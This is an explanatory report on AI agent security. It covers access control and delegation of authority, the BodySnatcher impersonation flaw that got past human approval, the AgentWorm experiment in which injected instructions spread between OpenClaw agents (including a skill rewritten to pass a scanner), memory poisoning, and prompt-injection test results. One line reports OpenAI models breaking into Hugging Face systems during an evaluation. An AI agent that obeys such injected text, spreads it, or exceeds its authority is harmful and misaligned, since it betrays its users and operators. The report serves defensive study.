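ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* explains that new systems also block access to any agent until an administrator has specified who may use it. Companies that upgrade an older system have to opt in. This rule would not have stopped the attack either, because the administrator in that case was entitled to use both agents. ServiceNow warns customers not to assume that these access lists control what an agent does once it is running. The same documentation, updated in September 2026, does not mention any change to the automatic grouping of agents into teams.

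### Authority that can shrink but not grow

AppOmni's main advice is to put agents in separate teams by task, so that an agent that reads strangers' text cannot recruit one that edits records. This is sensible, and easy for a company with few agents. But agents are useful partly because they can pass work to each other, so a company also needs a safe way for them to do it.

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes the problem as agents invoking tools in sequence "while no single human explicitly approves each step". If every agent in the chain inherits the administrator's full authority, each becomes as dangerous as the administrator's own account. Safe delegation gives each agent its own identity, records whom it acts for, and ensures that authority can only shrink as it passes from one agent to the next.

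An agent needs its own identity so that a company can restrict it or switch it off without locking out the person it works for. If the agent instead acts as the administrator, the logs may not show which of them changed a record. ServiceNow deals with part of this problem by naming the agent in its logs even when the agent's tools run as the user.

A record agent needs more than its own identity, because it may work for a hundred people with different permissions. Each request must also name the person behind it, so that the database can apply that person's limits. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a token that identifies the user without the agent holding the user's credentials.

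ServiceNow uses role masking to limit the authority a user passes to an agent. Its *Role masking in AI agents* sets out the rule that an agent can use only those of its user's roles that its builder has approved. Suppose an administrator has roles for reading tickets, editing tickets and managing accounts, and the builder has approved roles for reading tickets and editing help articles. The agent can then only read tickets. It can't edit help articles, because the administrator lacks that role.

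The rule applies at every layer, so the tool runs with only those of the user's roles that are also approved for the workflow, the agent and the tool. Adding another layer can remove roles but never add any.

As an exception, ServiceNow lets a company run an agent as an "AI user", an account with fixed roles that may exceed those of the person making the request. This is useful when employees need an agent to do one thing they aren't allowed to do themselves, but it puts the agent in the same position as Hardy's compiler. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, later components in the chain also check the AI user's permissions instead of the requester's. A hijacked agent can then use any permissions the AI user has beyond the requester's.

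### The same request with two kinds of permission

Limiting agents to single records would be stricter than limiting them by role. Suppose an administrator asks agents to categorise ticket 2, which an attacker wrote to steal the contents of ticket 1. The table compares agents that inherit all the administrator's permissions with agents that receive a short-lived access token that only allows them to read ticket 2.

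| Step | Full permissions | Token for reading ticket 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The administrator asks the categorising agent for a category | The agent can use everything the administrator can | The agent gets a token that names the agent, the administrator, ticket 2 and the action "read" |
| 2. The agent reads ticket 2 | The database allows it, and the attacker's text enters the agent's context | The same happens |
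| 3. The agent recruits the record agent to fetch ticket 1 | The database allows it, because the administrator may read ticket 1 | The record agent gets a token with the same limits, and the database refuses to open ticket 1 |
| 4. The record agent writes what it found into ticket 2 | The database allows it, and the attacker reads the contents of ticket 1 | The record agent has nothing to copy, and the database would refuse the edit anyway |

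The attacker's text works equally well on the model in both cases. The token prevents the theft because the database enforces the token's limits, and nothing written in a ticket can change them.

This works only if the record agent has no other authority. If it also had its own account with access to every ticket, it could ignore the token and use that account to fetch ticket 1. AWS recommends a limit on each agent's permissions that still holds if someone later changes its permissions for a particular task. This reduces the damage, but a limit that covers all of an agent's jobs will permit more than most of them need.

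The limits must also be set before the agent reads the ticket. If the agent could ask for a wider token afterwards and get it automatically, the attacker would only need to supply a convincing reason. In this example, the software could set the limits from the administrator's own action, such as selecting ticket 2 on the screen.

Many requests are harder to translate into a token. To save the category, the agent would need permission to change one field of ticket 2, and the attacker could then try to influence what the agent wrote there. To find similar tickets, it would have to read hundreds. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), lists as an open question how to give an agent least privilege when nobody can fully predict what it will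 need to do. If a company sets the limits too tightly, its agents will fail at ordinary work, and it may respond by removing the limits.

### Standards for passing on authority

#### OAuth token exchange

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to an account without handing over the password. Booth and colleagues note that MCP already uses it as its main way of authorising agents. An OAuth extension called token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 8693 in 2020, provides the closest match to the token in the example above. An agent presents its token to an authorisation server and asks for a new one for the next service. The new token can name both the user and the agent now acting for them, and can grant less access than the old one.

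The standard allows narrower tokens but does not require them, because each authorisation server decides how much access to grant. Earlier agents in a chain are listed only for the record, and services should not consider them when deciding whether to allow a request. A company that wants authority to shrink each time it is passed on therefore has to write that rule into its own authorisation server.

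#### Signed agent cards

The Agent2Agent protocol has let developers sign agent cards since a version released in July 2025, but signing is optional. As with signed tools, a valid signature does not show that the card is true or that the agent is safe. It also does not limit what the agent may do.

ServiceNow can connect to outside agents through this protocol. ServiceNow's *Integrating external AI agents* says administrators can describe an outside agent's role to help the orchestrator decide when to use it. A signature would help confirm which company's agent it is, but an administrator would still have to decide what to let the agent see.

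#### Signed payment mandates

A payment mandate is a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, a protocol for such mandates, in September 2025. The user can sign a specific basket, with its contents and price, or a more general instruction for the agent to act on later.

A signed basket protects the user well if they see the real contents before signing, because a hijacked agent cannot then change the seller or the amount without invalidating the signature. A general instruction leaves an attacker more room. If a user authorises any headphones under $200, an attacker's text can still steer the agent to a bad pair at $199, and the mandate will be valid. The $200 limit would at least rule out the $2,000 pair in Piet and colleagues' example.

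#### NIST's planned project

Booth and colleagues suggest a NIST project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing standards to agents. These include OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives running programs a cryptographic identity. The project would produce a practical guide with worked examples. Its first phase would cover agents inside a company but not those from untrusted outside sources, so it would be more useful for a case like ServiceNow's than for the malicious research assistant in Unit 42's test.

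NIST took comments until 2 April 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session description, reports more than 600 formal responses and says the demonstration project is still planned.

### Human approval and the flaw that got round it

AppOmni recommends ServiceNow's supervised mode, which is available now, for any tool that changes records or sends email. Supervision also depends on keeping one setting off, as it is by default. According to AppOmni, turning it on makes supervised tools run autonomously in any agent that has at least one autonomous tool.

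In the ticket attack, supervised mode would have given the administrator a chance to notice that an agent sorting one ticket was about to open another. The final edit would have been easier to miss, since an administrator might expect the agent to update the ticket it was working on. To catch it, the administrator would have needed the approval window to show the text the agent was about to write.

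Nguyen and colleagues argue that asking for approval at every step makes careless approval more likely, because a task divided among five agents can produce five requests where a person expected one. They also warn about systems that go ahead if nobody answers in time, since an attacker could send the request on a Friday evening. They did not measure how people behave, but refusing when nobody answers is the safer choice.

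Approval also fails if the attacker can pose as the person who gives it. The flaw that AppOmni named BodySnatcher, which led ServiceNow to remove the record agent, allowed this. ServiceNow let outside chat programs pass messages to its agents. The connection relied on a secret that was the same for every customer, and then accepted an email address as proof of who was writing. An outsider who knew an administrator's address could therefore "perform the operations that the impersonated user is entitled to perform", in the words of the US National Vulnerability Database, quoted in TechInformed's *The BodySnatcher breach that wasn't*.

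In Costello's demonstration, the outsider told the record agent to create a new account and make it an administrator. The tool was in supervised mode, so the agent stopped and asked for approval before each change. The outsider never saw these requests but sent approvals under the same false identity, and the agent made the changes. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later.

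### Genuine agents that follow an attacker

The main objection to relying on identity is that it proves who sent a request, but a genuine agent may already be hijacked. AppOmni's ticket test supports this objection. The administrator and both agents were real, and each request came from its stated source. If the agents had signed every message, all the signatures would have been valid, and the log would have accurately recorded that the administrator's agents copied a confidential ticket.

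A token can identify the user and the agent, but not the person whose text led the agent to make the request. Better identity checks would therefore have made no difference to the ticket attack. They would have stopped BodySnatcher, in which the agent followed instructions from an impostor posing as its user. AppOmni says that requiring a second proof of identity to link the accounts would have stopped that attack at the start.

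The objection is much weaker against limited authority, which does not depend on the agent being loyal. In the four-step example, the agent was hijacked from the second step onwards and still could not open ticket 1. Booth and colleagues seem to accept that some agents will be hijacked, since they ask for ways to limit the damage after an injection as well as to prevent one.

| Proposal | Position in 2026 | What a hijacked but genuine agent can still do |
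|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Published standard; narrower tokens are optional | Anything its token allows |
| Signed agent cards | Optional part of Agent2Agent | Everything it could do before |
| Signed payment mandates | Google announced a protocol in 2025 | Choose badly within a general mandate |
| NIST's project | Planned | Not yet applicable |
| Supervised mode | Available in ServiceNow | Anything a person approves by mistake |

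Limiting an agent's authority helps least when its task requires both private data and a way to pass it on. Suppose the administrator asks an agent to answer ticket 2 using some of the information in ticket 1. The agent needs permission to read ticket 1 and write to ticket 2, which is enough to copy all of ticket 1 to the attacker. Narrowing either permission would prevent the agent from doing its job. To allow the answer but stop the copying, the system would have to label the data from ticket 1 and check where it goes, which OAuth tokens do not do. Booth and colleagues list the tracking of data and its sources among the subjects NIST's project might cover.

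## Instructions that spread from agent to agent: the AgentWorm experiment

In the ServiceNow test, the attacker's text got one agent to recruit another, and the attack ended once the agents had copied the confidential ticket. An attacker can also tell an agent to pass the text on to other agents. The text then works like a computer worm, a malicious program that spreads from machine to machine without further help from its author. Zenity's WhatsApp demonstration hinted that this was possible.

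*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm of this kind and tests it on OpenClaw, the AI assistant mentioned earlier. In 63% of trials, an agent kept the attacker's text, carried out the attacker's task and sent the text on. The experiment took place in a laboratory, on an isolated network. The researchers, from universities in China and Singapore, reported the weaknesses to OpenClaw's developers before submitting the paper.

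### OpenClaw and the earlier Morris II worm

OpenClaw, which is open source, became public in November 2025 and had more than 40,000 active installations by April 2026, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026). *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that runs continuously and connects the agent to messaging services including WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. The user can send the agent a job from a phone, but other people and their agents can also message it if they share a group chat with it.

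The agent's standing instructions are in ordinary text files, one for its personality and another for its working rules and the steps it takes at the start of each session. OpenClaw loads these files into the system prompt every time without checking who last changed them. The agent can edit them itself, and it also keeps memory files. Users can add skills from the ClawHub marketplace, where attackers have already published malicious ones. A skill's setup instructions can direct the agent to change its own working rules.

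An earlier worm, Morris II, was named after the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in 1988. It targeted email assistants that look up old emails when they write new ones, so a planted email could end up in an outgoing message. Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* reports that researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and the software company Intuit tested it on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of AI threats, lists Morris II as an exercise from March 2024. The worm stopped working on an assistant once the assistant no longer retrieved the planted email. AgentWorm lasts longer because it changes the agent's own working rules.

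### Accepting, keeping and passing on an instruction

For an instruction to spread, an agent has to accept it, keep it and pass it on. Zhang and colleagues tested this with several copies of OpenClaw that had separate files and could communicate only through a simulated chat. They infected the first agent themselves and then let the agents talk. The infected agent had up to three attempts to persuade a new one, each lasting up to eight turns of conversation.

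The researchers tried three routes: a link to a web page, a recommendation to install a skill, and the attacker's text sent directly in the chat. They combined each route with three tasks, in which the infected agent was told to collect information about its computer, waste the computer's resources, or fetch further orders from the attacker's website. They ran each combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials.

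The researchers counted an agent in the first column of results below only if the instruction was in its file of working rules, so that column covers both accepting and keeping the instruction. They then restarted the agent to see whether it carried out the attacker's task, and gave it an ordinary request to see whether its reply included the instruction.

| Model | Kept the text | Carried out the task | Passed the text on | All three |
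|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Four of these models were among the ten most popular with OpenClaw users on one model marketplace. The researchers tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the rates may not apply to those companies' models.

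The skill route worked in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. This is probably because agents normally follow a skill's setup instructions when they install it. Repeated attempts also helped the attacker. Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, was infected in 22% of first attempts, but in 40% of trials when the already infected agent could try again.

Kimi-K2.5 also passed the text on more often than it carried out the attacker's task. After a restart, it sometimes refused to run a suspicious command but still sent the instructions to other agents. An owner who watched only for suspicious commands would not notice that the agent was spreading the instructions.

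In a separate test, the researchers followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops, where a hop is one transfer from an agent to the next. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. Some might have continued if the test had not stopped at five. But the test apparently used Minimax-M2.5, the researchers' default model and the easiest to infect, since they name no other. A mixed population of agents would therefore probably produce shorter chains.

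Direct messages did worse because each agent's model rewrote the text, which became vaguer and less commanding as it passed from agent to agent. A link or a skill leads every agent to the same original, which is more reliable for the attacker but gives defenders a single page or skill to take down.

The worm needed changes to work on Hermes Agent, a similar program by a different developer. Hermes scans skills before installing them, and it blocked the original versions of the worm's skill every time. After the researchers rewrote the skill to get past the scanner, the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model.

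### Contacts and the chance of infection

Whether a worm keeps spreading depends on how many other agents each infected agent infects. In the simplest model, the average is the number of contacts multiplied by the chance of infecting each one. An agent with 20 contacts and a 4% chance per contact infects 0.8 others on average. A hundred infected agents would infect about 80, which would infect about 64, and the outbreak would die out after about 500 infections in total. If the chance is 10%, each agent infects 2 others on average, so a hundred agents would infect about 200, which would infect about 400.

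If each agent has 20 contacts, the outbreak grows when the chance of infecting each contact is above 5%. A model with a 4% attack success rate might look safe when agents are tested singly, but with 50 contacts per agent, the number of new infections would double at every step. Reducing contacts works just as well as making the model more resistant. At a 10% chance of infection, cutting contacts from 20 to 8 lowers the average number of agents each infected agent infects from 2 to 0.8.

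Zhang and colleagues assumed that each agent interacts with five others per cycle. They calculated that an infected agent would infect 4.2 others per cycle if all the agents ran on Minimax-M2.5, and 2 if they all ran on Kimi-K2.5. In their projection for 40,000 agents, the infected share would settle at about 95% to 97% if owners cleaned up 5% of infected agents each cycle, and at 37% to 58% if they cleaned up half.

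These projections depend heavily on the figure of five contacts, which the researchers did not measure. In their model, the worm died out with one contact per cycle and half of the infected agents cleaned up.

Multiplying contacts by the chance of infection also leaves out a lot:

- Contacts overlap. Agents in the same group chat soon meet mostly agents that are already infected.
- Agents differ. A few may belong to many busy groups while most talk only to their owners, and they run on different models with different settings.
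- Conditions change. Owners notice strange messages, platforms block them, and the text may degrade as agents rewrite it.
- Chance matters early on. An agent with 20 contacts and a 10% chance of infecting each will infect nobody about 12% of the time.

The researchers' projection accounts for clean-up and for contacts that are already infected, but it assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts. They expect a real worm to spread more slowly than theirs did, partly because real chats have many other messages and people who might intervene.

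### Poisoned memory

An agent that keeps the attacker's instructions for longer has more chances to pass them on. Zhang and colleagues restarted 90 infected agents five times each. The instructions stayed in the working rules file of all 90, which isn't surprising, because OpenClaw presents that file to the model as its owner's rules. The agents carried out the attacker's task after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

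An attacker can also poison the agent's long-term memory, which has less authority than the working rules but can still influence later sessions. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a false policy in an OpenClaw agent's memory, and the agent then refused harmless requests in later sessions. They present this as an illustration and give no success rate. Deleting the message that delivered the false policy would not have stopped the refusals, because the agent had saved its own copy. Jin and colleagues warn that when several people share an agent, text saved in one person's session may also affect another's.

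Memory is harder to lock than working rules. An agent seldom needs to rewrite its rules, but it has to keep adding to its memory to remember what its user tells it.

Some worms do not need long-term memory. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack-finding system, found instructions that agents copied directly into their own emails and files. In one example, a user asked an agent to answer an email, and hidden instructions made the agent include the whole original message in its reply. The recipient's agent would receive the same instructions if it read the reply. OpenAI found this only in simulations, and its published examples show one agent copying the text, not a chain of infections.

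### Defences against the worm

Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of defence on four of the five models: written rules, limits on commands, and a sandbox (an isolated environment for the agent's tools). They did not test labelling memories with their source or limiting outgoing messages.

#### Protecting configuration files

The researchers first added written rules of the kind that OpenClaw users share online. General advice to be careful reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 55%, and a rule to treat outside content as data reduced it to 53%. The strictest version, which also barred the agent from changing its own files because of a chat message, web page or skill, reduced it to 37%. With five contacts, that still gives an average of 1.85 new infections. The rule and the attacker's text were in the same set of trusted instructions, and the model often followed the attacker's text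 because it was more specific.

Limits enforced by software had very different effects:

| Defence | Kept the text | Carried out the task | Passed the text on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Only a few harmless commands, or none | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zero for limiting commands is misleading. The agents could no longer carry out the attacker's tasks, but they could still edit their working rules and send messages, so the worm spread almost as well as before. Limiting commands would not affect an attacker whose task needed none.

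The sandbox stopped the worm because changes to the working rules disappeared at the end of the session. However, it also prevents the agent from making lasting changes that its user wants. A narrower control would let the agent read its working rules but require the owner to approve, outside the chat, any change to them. That would probably stop AgentWorm with less disruption, though Zhang and colleagues did not test it separately. Neither measure would reliably stop an agent from copying instructions into an email during the same session, as in OpenAI's simulation.

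OpenClaw's sandbox is optional, and few people seem to use it. Zhang and colleagues searched GitHub for public OpenClaw configuration files and found 14 from active installations and 36 backups. None of the files enabled the sandbox or limits on commands. The sample is small, and people who publish their configuration may not be typical users.

#### Marking the source of memories

If an agent saved the source of each memory, its software could treat a note from a group chat differently from an instruction from the owner. The software could let the agent use the note as information but stop the note from causing it to change its working rules or send messages. Zhang and colleagues recommend a related separation between trusted instructions and chat messages while the model is reading them, but warn that attackers might manipulate the labels that mark which is which.

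A label that only the model reads would be much weaker, since the model could still follow the labelled text. The rule about treating outside content as data had only a modest effect, which suggests that this is a real problem. The agent would also have to keep the label when it summarises several memories into one.

#### Limiting outgoing messages

A limit on outgoing messages reduces the number of contacts an infected agent can reach. If each contact has a 10% chance of infection, limiting an agent to five new recipients while it is infected would reduce the average number of agents it infects from 2 to 0.5. The limit should count recipients rather than messages, because a single post in a group chat can reach hundreds of agents. Cross recommends human approval for bulk messages, which would protect against a worm that messages many contacts at once. It would not catch a worm that spreads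 one reply at a time in emails the user asked the agent to send.

### Worms outside the laboratory

As of October 2026, there was no public report of a worm like AgentWorm spreading among real users' agents.

In the closest test on a widely used product, the security researcher Håkon Måløy made hidden instructions spread between Word documents through Microsoft's Copilot. When a user wrote a new document based on an infected one, Copilot copied the instructions into it (Joos, 2026, *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*). Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March 2026, but two attempted fixes failed, and Måløy published his findings after 144 days without a fix. This worm spreads only when people reuse documents, so it would probably spread more slowly than one in a group chat. But offices reuse documents often, and the hidden text could remain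 in a template for years.

Some worms use AI without hijacking anyone's agent. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) describes a laboratory worm that runs its own language model on the computers it takes over and spreads through known software flaws. On a test network of 33 machines, it reached an average of 20.4. Installing security updates would remove many of the flaws it uses, but protecting an agent's memory would not stop it.

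Agents can also coordinate harm without an outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

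## How far training and filters reduce hijacking

A worm can die out even if some agents still follow its instructions, so a model doesn't have to be immune to injection to be much safer. Developers train models to ignore injected instructions and add safeguards such as filters that scan what the agent reads. Judging by the developers' own tests, both have greatly reduced hijacking. But the headline figures understate how often an attacker who can keep trying gets through.

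### OpenAI's automated attacker

In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it had updated Atlas's agent after finding a new class of attacks in its own testing. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the company had used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack Atlas. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The process works like this:

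1. The attacker model drafts an injection, such as an email with instructions for the agent.
2. A simulator runs the Atlas agent to find out what it would do if it read the draft.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the draft, and goes through several rounds before choosing a final version.
4. The attacker learns from its successes and failures, so its later attacks tend to be stronger.
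5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the attacker, concentrating on the attacks that still work. The agent learns to ignore the injected instructions and keep to the user's request.

OpenAI then runs the attacker against the new version. Reinforcement learning suits this job because an attack may take many steps, and often only the end shows whether it worked. The company reports attacks that led the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, some using strategies that its human testers had not found.

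In the demonstration OpenAI published, the attacker planted an email with instructions to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf instead.

OpenAI's attacker has the advantage of reading the agent's full reasoning, which the company does not show to outsiders. Zenity's researchers got past Atlas's protections without that access. OpenAI received their report 20 days after its announcement, although the researchers may have developed the attack before the update.

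The announcement explains the method but gives no success rates from before or after the update, so it doesn't show how much safer Atlas became. OpenAI accepts that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and says the work is meant to make attacks harder and more expensive. It also advises users to keep the agent signed out of accounts it doesn't need and to give it narrow instructions. A broad instruction, such as to do whatever the user's email requires, makes the agent easier to hijack.

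OpenAI's later attack-finding system, GPT-Red, learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI reports in *GPT-Red* (July 2026) that its latest models already scored so well on the commonly used tests that the tests could no longer show much improvement.

### Results from the developers' own tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model, reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in automated tests based on GPT-Red, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that succeeded fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's approach to train its models, so these results may overstate how well Astra would resist an unfamiliar attacker.

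OpenAI also had Astra tested by Gray Swan, a security company that holds contests in attacking AI models. The test used 1,810 attacks from contests held by April 2026. Each attack planted instructions meant to make an agent steal or destroy data, take over systems or make payments while it was writing code, using tools or operating a computer. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

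In a third test, OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task and let it find a simulated message board, where other agents appeared to have left requests for private information and illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the requests in 52% of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the requests.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in the same month as Astra, did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but Anthropic warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Opus 5 was already hard to hijack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that the attack success rate in a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

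The Decoder's title overstates the result. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, zero successful attacks would still be compatible with about 2% of those situations being vulnerable. The sample isn't random, because Anthropic chose the scenarios, and attackers will choose different ones. Schneier (2026) is more cautious in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. He thinks prompt injection can't be prevented in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

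The figures above are recent, but both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, and the blogger thezvi discusses the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Some of the older figures are among the most useful because they compare the same model with and without its safeguards. In November 2025 Anthropic published browser tests in which an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Three months later it published results for Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reports varied greatly with the setting. Each row of the table gives the result of a different test, so the rows are not directly comparable.

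| Model and setting | Attempts | What the rate counts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | Share of all attacks that worked | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | Chance of success | 17.8% | No figure |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | Chance of at least one success | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | Chance of at least one success | 0% | No figure |
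| GPT-6 Astra, coding, tools and computer use | 15 | Chance of at least one success | No figure | 8.5% |

In the first test, the safeguards stopped more than four fifths of the attacks that would have worked, but in the graphical-interface test they lowered the attacker's chance of success by only about a quarter. The models and tests differ, but part of the gap is probably because the first rate counts individual attacks, while the second counts whether at least one of 200 attempts succeeds. A filter that stops most attacks will still miss some, so repeated attempts make a success more likely.

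### Why different tests cannot be ranked

The gap between Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% is weak evidence that Opus 5 is harder to hijack, even though both figures come from Gray Swan tests that allow 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both companies' results, with a rate of 20.0% in the Anthropic results that Schneier quotes and 27.0% in OpenAI's card. Those two rates for the same model differ by about as much as Opus 5's and Astra's do, so the tests must have differed in some way, perhaps in the choice of attacks or in the model's settings.

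Different tests can reverse the order of the models. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three variants, Sol, Terra and Luna. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, Luna was the most resistant in OpenAI's automated tests of indirect attacks, with 2.94% succeeding, and Sol was the least resistant, at 3.77%. In the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published, Sol was the most resistant of the three, at 20.0%, and Luna was much less resistant, at 43.9%.

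Some developers publish much less. VentureBeat compared four companies' documents in spring 2026 and found no prompt injection results for Google's Gemini 3.x models and only one score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on known attacks.

Models would be easier to compare if one outside organisation ran the same test on all of them. In December, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that covers indirect prompt injection. It says that it funds these tests itself and controls what it publishes. It also does private testing for AI developers, so some of the companies it measures are its customers. Its policy on conflicts of interest is public, and others can examine the results.

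### A 1% success rate over 100 attempts

If each attempt to hijack an agent has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at 69 attempts.

Real attempts are usually less independent than this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan results for one, ten and 100 attempts. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% within ten tries and 99% within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

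Such a gap arises mainly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. A 1% average could mean that each attempt has a 1% chance of success on every task, in which case 100 attempts would hijack the agent on about 63% of tasks. It could also mean that attacks always succeed on one task in 100 and never on the rest, in which case the attacker would succeed on 1% of tasks however often they tried. Real agents are somewhere in between, so testers need to measure the effect of repeated attempts rather than just calculate it from the success rate of single attempts.

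Sending the same text to 100 users may add little to an attacker's chance of hijacking at least one agent, because the agents may all run on the same model. For the same reason, text that works on one agent may work on most of them.

Attempts are also not independent when the attacker learns from each failure. Each new attempt then has a better chance of success, so the total chance can rise faster than the formula predicts. The attacker can learn in private, as Zenity's researchers did with their calendar invitation. If the earlier failures happen on the attacker's own computer, a company that blocks an account after a few suspicious messages would not see them.

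### Why fixed test sets flatter a defence

A fixed test set contains attacks written earlier, usually for other models or defences. Developers can train on those attacks or similar ones, so a model can approach a perfect score without becoming much harder for a new attacker to hijack. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models scored at or near the maximum on them.

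The Gray Swan set has some of this weakness. Skilled people wrote its attacks, which are much stronger than stock phrases. But the attacks date from April 2026 or earlier, and nobody had revised them against Astra, which came out in September. Fifteen attempts from such a set measure how well the model resists 15 existing attacks. A person who could watch each attack fail and rewrite it might succeed more often.

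Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a second study in which attackers with full access to the system succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of the eight agent defences tested. Not every attacker has that much access, so the second result is closer to a worst case.

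Adaptive testing can also miss weaknesses. *AutoPI* points out that an automated attacker may keep revising its text while using only one technique. A test with such an attacker would overstate how well the agent resists other techniques.

### More attacks and a weaker defence

This problem also affects training, because developers retrain their agents on whatever the automated attacker finds. In *PIPETTE* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues at universities in Canada, China and Sweden tested whether a more successful attacker produces a better-defended agent.

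The researchers ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model on 68.75% of them and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies against three kinds of attack that neither copy had been trained on. The result below for each copy is from whichever of the three did the most damage. The last line is for an attack tool the researchers built themselves.

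| Source of the training attacks | Successful attacks collected | Test tasks hijacked after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| PISmith | 7,132 | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| PIPETTE's attacker | 8,299 | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |

PISmith collected far more attacks than RL-Hammer but produced the weaker defence. The same happened in three of the four combinations of model and training method that the researchers tried. The differences are small, at most eight tasks out of 40. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* also points out that simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected model on these 40 tasks. The percentages would therefore probably be lower on an ordinary set of tasks.

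He and colleagues think the tools kept reusing a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both tools earn extra reward for variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such variations learns to resist a few tricks but may remain vulnerable to others.

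PIPETTE gives its attacker extra reward for finding new tricks rather than new wording. A language model describes how each successful attack redirected the agent, and the system reduces these descriptions to a list of basic strategies. When the attacker finds another injection, a model scores from 0 to 1 how fully the known strategies explain it. The extra reward is 1 minus that score if the injection works and 0 if it fails, so a reworded old trick gets almost none. PIPETTE's attacker collected the most attacks of all and still produced the best defence, so a large collection does no harm if it is also varied.

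The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the three collections also differed in size and in how the tools gathered them, and the researchers have not checked their scoring model against human judgement.

The full PIPETTE system also changes how the agent is trained to behave. Before each action, the agent must check whether what it just read contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether the action serves something the user asked for. The agent may use facts from a web page but may not take new goals from it. These checks would be well suited to an email that demands a resignation letter, but they seem less suited to Zenity's invitation, where the attacker presented the extra steps as the way to accept the meeting.

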